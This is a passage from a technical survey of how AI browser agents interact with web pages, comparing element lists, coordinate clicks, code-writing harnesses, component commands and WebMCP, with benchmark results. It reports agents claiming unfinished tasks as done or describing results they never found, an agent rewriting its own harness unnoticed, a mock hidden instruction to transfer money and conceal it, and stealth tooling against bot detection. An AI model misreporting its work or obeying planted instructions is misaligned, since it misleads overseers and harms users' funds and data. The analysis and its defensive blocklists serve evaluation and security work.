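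Agreement at that level can hide a sizeable bias. For Claude Computer Use 3.7, people counted 169 successes in 300 tasks and WebJudge counted 142. The two disagreed on 53 runs. If *x* is the number of real successes that WebJudge rejected and *y* the number of failures it accepted, then

x + y = 53 and x − y = 169 − 142 = 27

which gives x = 40 and y = 13. WebJudge rejected about a quarter of the real successes and accepted a tenth of the failures. The choice of model matters too. Operator scored 61.3% with human judges, 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o.

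Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Steel.dev lists Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0% and Claude 4.5 at 55.0% when humans score them, but at 57.3% and 59.3% when WebJudge does.

Judges also make mistakes when they see too little evidence or trust the agent too much. A final screenshot may not show which filters the agent applied, so Dong and colleagues add the addresses the agent visited and the requests the browser sent. The rules on OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* exclude the agent's own statements from the evidence, because an agent may describe results it never found. The rules also require agents to start from the given site, not from Google.

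Müller argues that a judge of this kind is outdated, because an agent that collects data with code leaves little evidence on the screen and looks as if it made the data up. Browser Use therefore built its own judge, which it says it aligned with human judgments, and published its prompts, results and verdicts. Others can check the 97% score, but it isn't comparable with scores from people or from WebJudge.

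### Comparisons that isolate the option list

To measure what the option list contributes, a test has to keep the model and the tasks the same and change only what the model reads or how it names an element. Few of the tests on unseen sites do this:

| Comparison | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| TimeWarp, by kind of input | HTML, accessibility tree or screenshot | The observation |
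| WorkArena tests by Enomoto and colleagues | Accessibility tree or HTML | The observation, in one company's software |
| SeeAct with and without a person to find the element | Who matches the description to the page | Grounding |
| Browser Use and SeeAct with the same model | The whole agent program | Neither the list nor the model |
| List agents and Operator | The program, the method and the model | Nothing |

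Browser Use and SeeAct differ in their prompts, their use of screenshots and how they choose elements, so the ten-point gaps can't be attributed to how either one writes its list. The gaps do show that a score depends on both the model and the program.

Other tests keep the program fixed and vary the model. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) tested third-party models in one program on 180 long tasks on live sites, with the same judge for all of them. Scores ranged from 31.0 to 81.3 out of 100. GPT-6 Luna scored 36.2 at low reasoning effort and 69.2 at maximum effort, a larger difference than most of the differences between kinds of input.

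*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) tested three models on five tasks, using both an ordinary site and a version redesigned for agents. Success was higher on the redesigned site for all five tasks. The gain was unlikely to be due to chance on three of them, which involved extracting exact information, comparing products and choosing under several constraints. As in Gao's tests of components, the improvement came without any change to the agent.

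### Missing options, wrong choices and blocked visitors

The most direct way to tell whether the list caused a failure is to check whether it contained the right element when the agent picked a wrong one. On Mind2Web's unseen sites, MindAct's ranker had left the right element out of the list in only about a quarter of such cases.

Xue and colleagues found that 57.7% of Operator's failures came from wrong or missing filters and sorting, and 19.6% from navigating off course. It often overlooked a date or set the wrong price range. Operator works from screenshots, so these errors didn't happen because an encoder had omitted the filters, and an agent with a perfect option list could make the same mistakes.

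Some sites stop the agent before either problem arises. Many try to detect automated visitors and respond with a CAPTCHA, a limit on requests or a refusal to load. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, sent a Browser Use agent with GPT-5 to the sites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The agent had to find out how to request one's own data under Californian law and open any form without submitting it. From trial runs, the researchers drew up six categories of failure:

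| Failure | Example | Could a better option list help? |
|---|---|---|
| Security barrier | A CAPTCHA or bot detector blocks the agent | No |
| Navigation | The agent never finds the form | Yes, if the list left out the link |
| Interaction | The agent finds the form but doesn't reveal all its fields | Yes, if the list left out a control |
| Content format | The instructions are in a PDF that the agent can't read | Not without reading the PDF |
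| Agent instability | The plan or the output is malformed | Probably not |
| Automation instability | The browser crashes or times out | No |

Navigation and interaction failures can come from either the list or the plan, so these categories alone don't identify the cause. The agent also had to classify its own failures, a step Sun and colleagues introduced because Browser Use's built-in success signal sometimes reported a finished task when the agent had stopped halfway through a form.

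They counted blocked visits as failures and did not try to disguise the agent. Online-Mind2Web instead leaves out sites with strong bot protection, so it better measures how well agents use pages but overstates how often they would succeed on an arbitrary site. The sites it keeps may still block some agents and not others. Müller lists "the stealthiest browser infrastructure" among the additions to Browser Use's agent, so part of its lead over rivals may come from accessing sites that blocked them.

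## Alternatives to a fixed list of options

A browser agent can operate a page without choosing from a list of elements by clicking at a position on the screen, running a program that the model writes, or calling functions that the site provides. Each method reaches some controls that an encoder would miss, but requires more from the model or the site.

### Clicking by screen coordinates

In the first method, the software sends the model a screenshot and the model replies with a position in pixels. OpenAI's Operator made this widely known in January 2025. Browserbase's *Evolving computer use with code*, by a company that sells browser infrastructure for agents, shows a reply in roughly this form:

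```json
{"type": "click", "button": "left", "x": 156, "y": 50}
```

When a model clicks by screen position, the click goes to whatever is at that point, however the developer marked up the page. On the flight page, the model can click the box labeled "Departure date" even though it is only a plain container. It can also click a button inside a closed shadow root, a card field in another company's frame, or a cell drawn on a canvas.

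Small targets are harder to click accurately from a screenshot. In October 2025, Vardanyan tested ChatGPT Atlas, an OpenAI browser that appeared to work from screenshots, on date pickers with cells 24 pixels wide. Atlas frequently failed to select the right day, and sometimes spent several minutes on one calendar. Vardanyan also tried drawing a grid over the screenshot so that the model could answer with a grid position such as "4x7" instead of estimating pixels. A grid fine enough for targets that small covered the page's text and icons.

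A small scaling error can make a click miss its target. A click aimed at the centre of a 24-pixel calendar cell can be off by at most 12 pixels and still hit it. If the model's coordinates are 2% too large, a click meant for x = 300 lands 6 pixels to the right and still hits the cell, but one meant for x = 900 lands 18 pixels to the right and selects the next day. Browserbase found that resizing the window made models miss buttons, which it attributes to their training on screenshots of particular sizes. *CI4A* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run, excluded from its results, in which a small difference in display settings shifted the coordinates so much that every click on a date failed.

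A screenshot also normally shows only one screen of the page, so the model has to scroll to find out whether there are more controls further down. A text list can include those controls.

### Falling back from one method to the other

Many agents combine screenshots with page structure, and there is good evidence that the screenshots help. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 with and without screenshots in three agent programs that read a page's text, on two of WebArena's sites. Success was higher with screenshots in all six comparisons, by 3.8 to 9.7 points.

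The agent in *Avenir-Web* clicks by coordinates first and uses the page's structure as a fallback. To enter text, it clicks the field's position and types. If the text doesn't appear, it looks for the field in the page's structure, and if that fails, it searches all the input fields for the nearest or most similar one. For drop-down menus, it starts with the page's structure and sets the value by script, because clicking by coordinates often can't reach a standard menu's choices.

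With Gemini 3 Pro, this agent completed 53.7% of Online-Mind2Web's live tasks, as judged by a language model. The older list-based agents scored between 26% and 30% with the same judge, but they used GPT-4o. A smaller test, on 50 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, gives better evidence about the fallback. Removing the combined method of finding elements lowered success from 48% to 40%, a difference of four tasks that could be chance. Removing the planner, which looks up guides to the site before starting, reduced the number of completed tasks by six.

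Vardanyan's agent reads the accessibility tree first and requests a screenshot only when the tree lacks something it needs. A separate vision model can then find the clickable areas in the screenshot and return them in the same format as the list, for example as `ref=5 "14 November"`. The main model picks from these entries like any others. The date's position is still an estimate, so a click may miss a small calendar cell.

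This agent completed 45 of 53 challenges in WebGames, a set of small interactive tests. The best browser agent that WebGames' makers had tried completed about half, but the two agents also differed in their tools and prompts. Of the eight challenges this agent failed, five required fine visual judgement, such as copying a pattern pixel by pixel, and two were arcade games that moved too fast for an agent taking three to five seconds per action.

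Browserbase also tried a hybrid of pictures and text. Benchmark scores improved, but on long tasks the hybrid quickly filled the model's context window, and the company then turned to code.

### Letting the model write browser code

A model that writes code can combine many actions in one reply. Suppose the flight search has returned a page of results, and the user wants the cheapest. In Playwright, the model might write:

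```python
rows = page.get_by_role("listitem").all()
best = min(rows, key=lambda row: fare(row.inner_text()))
best.get_by_role("button", name="Select").click()
```

Here `fare` is another short function written by the model that extracts the price from a row's text. The program compares 12 flights as easily as two, and the model never has to read the rows. But the code has to match the page's structure. If the site uses plain containers instead of list items, `rows` is empty and the program fails. If a row also shows the price of a checked bag, `fare` might return that instead, and the program would select the wrong flight without raising an error.

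Browser Use, whose first agents relied on numbered lists, became one of the strongest advocates of using code instead in 2026. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, Zunic, a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Browser Use, argues that agents fail because developers give them an incomplete set of actions, and recommends allowing nearly everything first and adding restrictions later. A second post, *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, extends the argument to the company's own element extractors, DOM indexers and click functions, which it treats as constraints that a well-trained model has to work around.

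The argument relies on models' training data, which contains so much text about CDP, Chrome's low-level interface, that models can write commands for it directly. The company's replacement, Browser Harness, is about 600 lines long. It keeps a connection to Chrome open and provides a few simple functions, which the agent may rewrite. The developers had forgotten to include a function for uploading files, so an agent wrote one during a task and used it to upload the file. The developers found out only when they read the changes to the code.

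Ready-made functions can also hide failures. In the *Show HN* launch post, gregpr07 describes a `click()` that reports success on a site where nothing happened, so the model continues with a false idea of the page. An agent that can read and change the function has a better chance of finding out why the click failed, but it still has to notice the failure first.

Browser Use sells agents and hosted browsers, and its evidence for the harness is anecdotal. Zunic offered a Mac Mini to the first person to find a task the harness failed, excluding CAPTCHAs and two-factor logins. Neither post reports a controlled test in which the same model attempts the same tasks with and without an element indexer. Not long before, the company had argued the reverse, writing that agents shouldn't need to know the details of CDP.

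Browserbase's experience supports part of the argument. It had built Stagehand around three commands, but came to see them as limits on newer models. It then let models write code for a new version of Stagehand, and they consistently failed, even though the new commands were designed to resemble Playwright's. Written instructions didn't solve this. The models had learned Playwright in training, so Browserbase let them write Playwright code and automatically translated it into Stagehand's commands. Freedom to write code therefore helps mainly when the model knows the library well. Code replaced the fixed actions, but Browserbase kept a tool that gives the model a shortened text version of the page.

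Readers of the launch post were more worried about security. One posted a mock instruction like those an attacker might hide in a page, telling the agent to transfer the user's money and conceal the transfer. An agent with full control of a logged-in browser could carry out such an instruction, since no click function restricts its actions.

### Webwright

Microsoft Research has published more systematic results on having the model write code. *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) gives the model a terminal and a folder for its files instead of fixed browser actions. The whole program has about 1,000 lines. At each step the model writes a command, which often runs a Playwright script, and reads the output. It can open several browsers, choose when to take screenshots, and discard a browser session that has gone wrong. The process produces a script that can perform the task again.

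Early versions of the agent often declared a task finished when it wasn't, so Lu and colleagues added a check. The agent must run its final script from the beginning in an empty folder, save logs and screenshots, and judge from these, not from memory, whether it succeeded. If it judges that it failed, the software ignores its claim to be finished and the agent keeps working. The software also condenses the history into a summary every 20 steps.

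On Online-Mind2Web, Webwright completed 86.7% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 84.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, as judged by a language model, with a limit of 100 steps. It completed about 82% within the first 50 steps, and the next 50 added three or four points. The average cost per task was $2.37 with GPT-5.4 and $6.09 with Claude, which took fewer steps but had higher prices.

Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web as an ordinary screenshot agent that predicted coordinates, and Webwright did better at all three levels of difficulty. The gap was also large on Odysseys, a set of 200 long tasks that often span several sites, where Webwright scored 60.1% and GPT-5.4 alone scored 33.5%. These comparisons are stronger than most because both systems used the same model. But the Online-Mind2Web baseline didn't choose from a list of options, so the result can't show that code works better than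 a list. It also doesn't separate the effect of code from that of Webwright's other parts, such as the check at the end.

Lu and colleagues describe clicking, typing and scrolling as more general than code, since they work wherever a person can work, and recommend falling back on them when a page is hard to control by code. They also turned a large model's finished scripts into reusable tools with adjustable inputs, which gives a small model such as Qwen3.5-9B a list of options to choose from. On sites with more than five such tools, Qwen3.5-9B could select the right ones and complete tasks.

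### When ready-made tools help

A ready-made tool is useful only if it fits the task and still works. Lou and colleagues compared three sets of tools on WebArena, using five models. In one set, people had collected the websites' own programming interfaces, which exchange data with the site's server directly. Models had written the other two sets by exploring the sites and saving sequences of actions. This table gives the change in task success, in points, when the agents received the tools:

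| Model using the tools | Interfaces collected by people | Tools written by GPT-5-mini | Tools written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | +19.6 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +16.5 | +2.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral Large | +14.6 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | +12.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |

The interfaces helped every model. Tools written by a model helped mainly models weaker than the one that wrote them. GPT-5 did slightly worse with these tools, though its losses are small enough to be chance. When Lou and colleagues had GPT-5 write the tools instead, on one site for each of the two programs, all three GPT-5 models improved at least a little.

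The large gains in the first column are partly due to a weak starting point. The program that used the interfaces had no screenshots, and GPT-5 completed 36.5% of tasks in it without tools and 49.9% with them. In the program tested with tools from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 completed 52.9% without those tools, using only ordinary browser actions. A better agent program can therefore help more than a good set of tools.

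Tools also generally increased token use in all three programs. The increase was largest with the collected interfaces, which averaged 437 per website, and the agent took extra steps to search through them. Many of GPT-4o's tools went unused because they covered whole tasks too specific to come up again. Lou and colleagues recommend tools for short, predictable operations, with the agent making the decisions. GPT-5 did better when they rewrote GPT-4o's tools as plain instructions, which it could follow in part or ignore, but GPT-5-nano did not benefit in the same way.

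### Components with their own commands

The most dependable author of such tools may be the developer of the site. CI4A, the system that Qiu and colleagues built, adds commands to the parts from which developers assemble pages. They modified 23 kinds of component in Ant Design, a widely used library, so that each one publishes its current state, the commands it accepts and the limits on their inputs. If the flight page used such a date picker, the agent's observation might contain:

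```
datepicker "Departure date"  value: empty
  setValue(date)   format YYYY-MM-DD
```

One command then sets the date, so the agent doesn't have to open a calendar, move to March and find the right cell, or guess the required format. If the value breaks a rule, the component rejects it with an explanation. For controls without such commands, the agent falls back on clicking and typing.

To test this, Qiu and colleagues rebuilt the pages of WebArena with Ant Design and ran 182 tasks. All the agents in the table used GPT-5:

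| Agent | What it read | Task success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOccam | Accessibility tree | 69.2% | 9.4 |
| AgentOccam | Accessibility tree and screenshot | 70.3% | 10.4 |
| CI4A's agent | Accessibility tree with component commands | 75.3% | 4.2 |
| CI4A's agent | Numbered screenshot with component commands | 86.3% | 4.7 |

With CI4A's commands, the agent needs far fewer steps. For multi-level menus, such as province, city and district, the average fell from 4.2 steps to 1.1 because the agent could see every level before opening the menu. The effect on success is less certain. With text input, the gain is about 11 tasks out of 182. With screenshots it is about 29, but CI4A's agent also plans and checks its actions differently from AgentOccam, and these results don't separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the commands.

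The agent had these commands only because the researchers installed them on every page. A site built with another library, or with an unmodified copy of Ant Design, has none of them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents might one day add the commands to live pages themselves, but an agent would first have to recognise each component, which is the same problem the encoder faces.

### A shop rebuilt for agents

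A site can also help agents without adding commands. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* compares two versions of an online shop with the same products, prices and checkout. The version for agents had more labels, buttons with the product and its stock in their attributes, product data in separate files, and extra pages of evidence and dates. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast each attempted five tasks ten times per version through Browser Use, for 300 runs in total.

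The agents fully succeeded in 89.3% of 150 runs on the rebuilt shop and 49.3% of 150 runs on the ordinary one. They averaged 6.5 steps on the rebuilt shop and 9.3 on the ordinary one. Many runs on the ordinary shop reached the right product or page but gave an incomplete answer. Counting partial successes raises the rates to 91.3% and 78%, so most of the 40-point gap came from more complete answers on the rebuilt shop.

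The improvement was also uneven. Full success rose from about 20% of runs to over 90% in the two tasks that gained most, extracting product details and comparing products, but finding a shop policy gained only about seven points. Because the rebuilt version changed many things at once, the test can't show which changes a shop should make first. Some of the changes added information instead of describing existing controls better. Gao's finding that extra ARIA attributes alone made no consistent difference suggests the product data may have mattered more than the labels.

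### WebMCP

WebMCP is a proposal for a common way to offer actions to agents. A page's script registers a function, with a description and a list of inputs, and an agent in the browser can call it. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) uses a flight-search tool as its example. For the search from Oslo to Lisbon, the airline's code might look like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
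  name: "search_flights",
  description: "Find flights. Use three-letter airport codes.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      from: { type: "string" },
      to:   { type: "string" },
      date: { type: "string", format: "date" }
    },
    required: ["from", "to", "date"]
  },
  execute: async ({ from, to, date }) =>
    JSON.stringify(await searchFlights(from, to, date))
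});
```

The agent sends OSL, LIS and the date in one call instead of taking seven steps to type and click through the form. The description also specifies whether the site takes a city or an airport code. The model still chooses from a list, but the site's developer has written the entries, and each one can cover a whole procedure.

By early December 2026, the proposal was still experimental. The draft, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is edited by engineers from Microsoft and Google and states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one. Chrome offers the feature through an origin trial, which lets a site turn on an unfinished feature for its visitors for a limited time. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) dates the trial from version 149 in May to version 156. Edge had kept the feature behind a developer setting, but Microsoft's documentation of 2 December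 explains how to register for an origin trial there too. Apple opposes the proposal for Safari, for reasons that include privacy, security and duplication of existing features, according to web-platform-dx's *document.modelContext*, a page that tracks browser support. Firefox has taken no position.

Few sites and agents use WebMCP so far. In August, Tiwari, whose company sells tests for a rival way of connecting agents to services, put deployment near zero and wrote that no mainstream agent called such tools. By September this had begun to change. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, reports that ChatGPT's built-in browser supported WebMCP and that OpenAI and Google were campaigning for sites to adopt it. Developers who adopted it early had to revise their code because the group removed some functions in March and moved the rest in July.

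WebMCP works only where the site cooperates, and only for the actions the site chooses to offer. An airline might provide a tool for booking but not for cancelling, so the agent would have to use the page to cancel. The tools also run with the user's login, so an agent misled by hidden instructions on another site can call them with all of the user's permissions. Tiwari advises developers not to register actions such as deleting an account or placing an order unless a person must confirm them.

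### What the list still offers

A numbered list works on sites that haven't been adapted for agents, and a fairly small model can use one. The 8-billion-parameter model that Ishmam and Marino tested did far better with the accessibility tree than with plain screenshots. Small models can sometimes use coordinates too. A similar model completed 25.7% of Online-Mind2Web tasks as the main model in *Avenir-Web*, with plans from a much larger model.

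Using a list is also cheap. Vardanyan's agent, running on GPT-5.1, found and bought the cheapest products in a test shop in 30 steps for about 15 cents. Webwright averaged $2.37, 16 times as much. This comparison is rough, because the tasks were very different and Webwright used GPT-5.4, whose tokens cost up to twice as much. Webwright also produces a script that can run again for much less, but the script has little value for a task that someone needs done only once.

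Choosing from a list leaves a readable record of each action. A developer can see from a log entry such as `click 5, button "Search"` which control the model picked, and can find the alternatives in the stored list. To interpret a log of coordinates, the developer also needs the screenshot. Webwright keeps its code and screenshots too, but one of its steps can contain a loop with dozens of clicks.

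A designer can also restrict the agent by leaving options out. If the agent may search for flights but not buy them, a few lines of code can remove the relevant buttons before the model sees the page:

```python
BLOCKED = ["pay", "buy", "delete", "transfer"]
options = [e for e in elements
           if not any(word in e.name.lower() for word in BLOCKED)]
```

The model can't select a button that has no index, and the software rejects any index the model invents. This holds even if hidden instructions on a page have taken over the model, which is why Vardanyan prefers such rules to warnings in the prompt. Vardanyan's agent applies a similar rule at the moment of the click, blocking clicks on elements whose labels contain words such as "refund" or "delete" unless the user has confirmed. The same approach can protect private information. For example, an agent that recruits on LinkedIn can receive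 the page without the inbox, which prevents it from leaking the messages there.

Because such a rule depends on labels, it would miss a payment button named "Submit form" or one labelled in Norwegian, and it would needlessly remove a link called "Payment options". Allowing only approved controls is safer, but on an unseen site nobody knows their names in advance. Removing the button from the list also works only if the agent has no other way to reach it. An agent that can press Enter in a form may submit the order without clicking anything, and one that can click by coordinates or write its own code isn't restricted by the list. Software can check which element lies under a pair of coordinates before clicking, but this doesn't identify a button drawn on a canvas. For agents that write code, Browserbase recommends limits outside the page, such as a list of permitted sites, controls on network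 traffic and an isolated environment for the code. These can keep an agent away from a bank's website, but they are less useful on the airline's own site, where the search and the purchase may use the same address.
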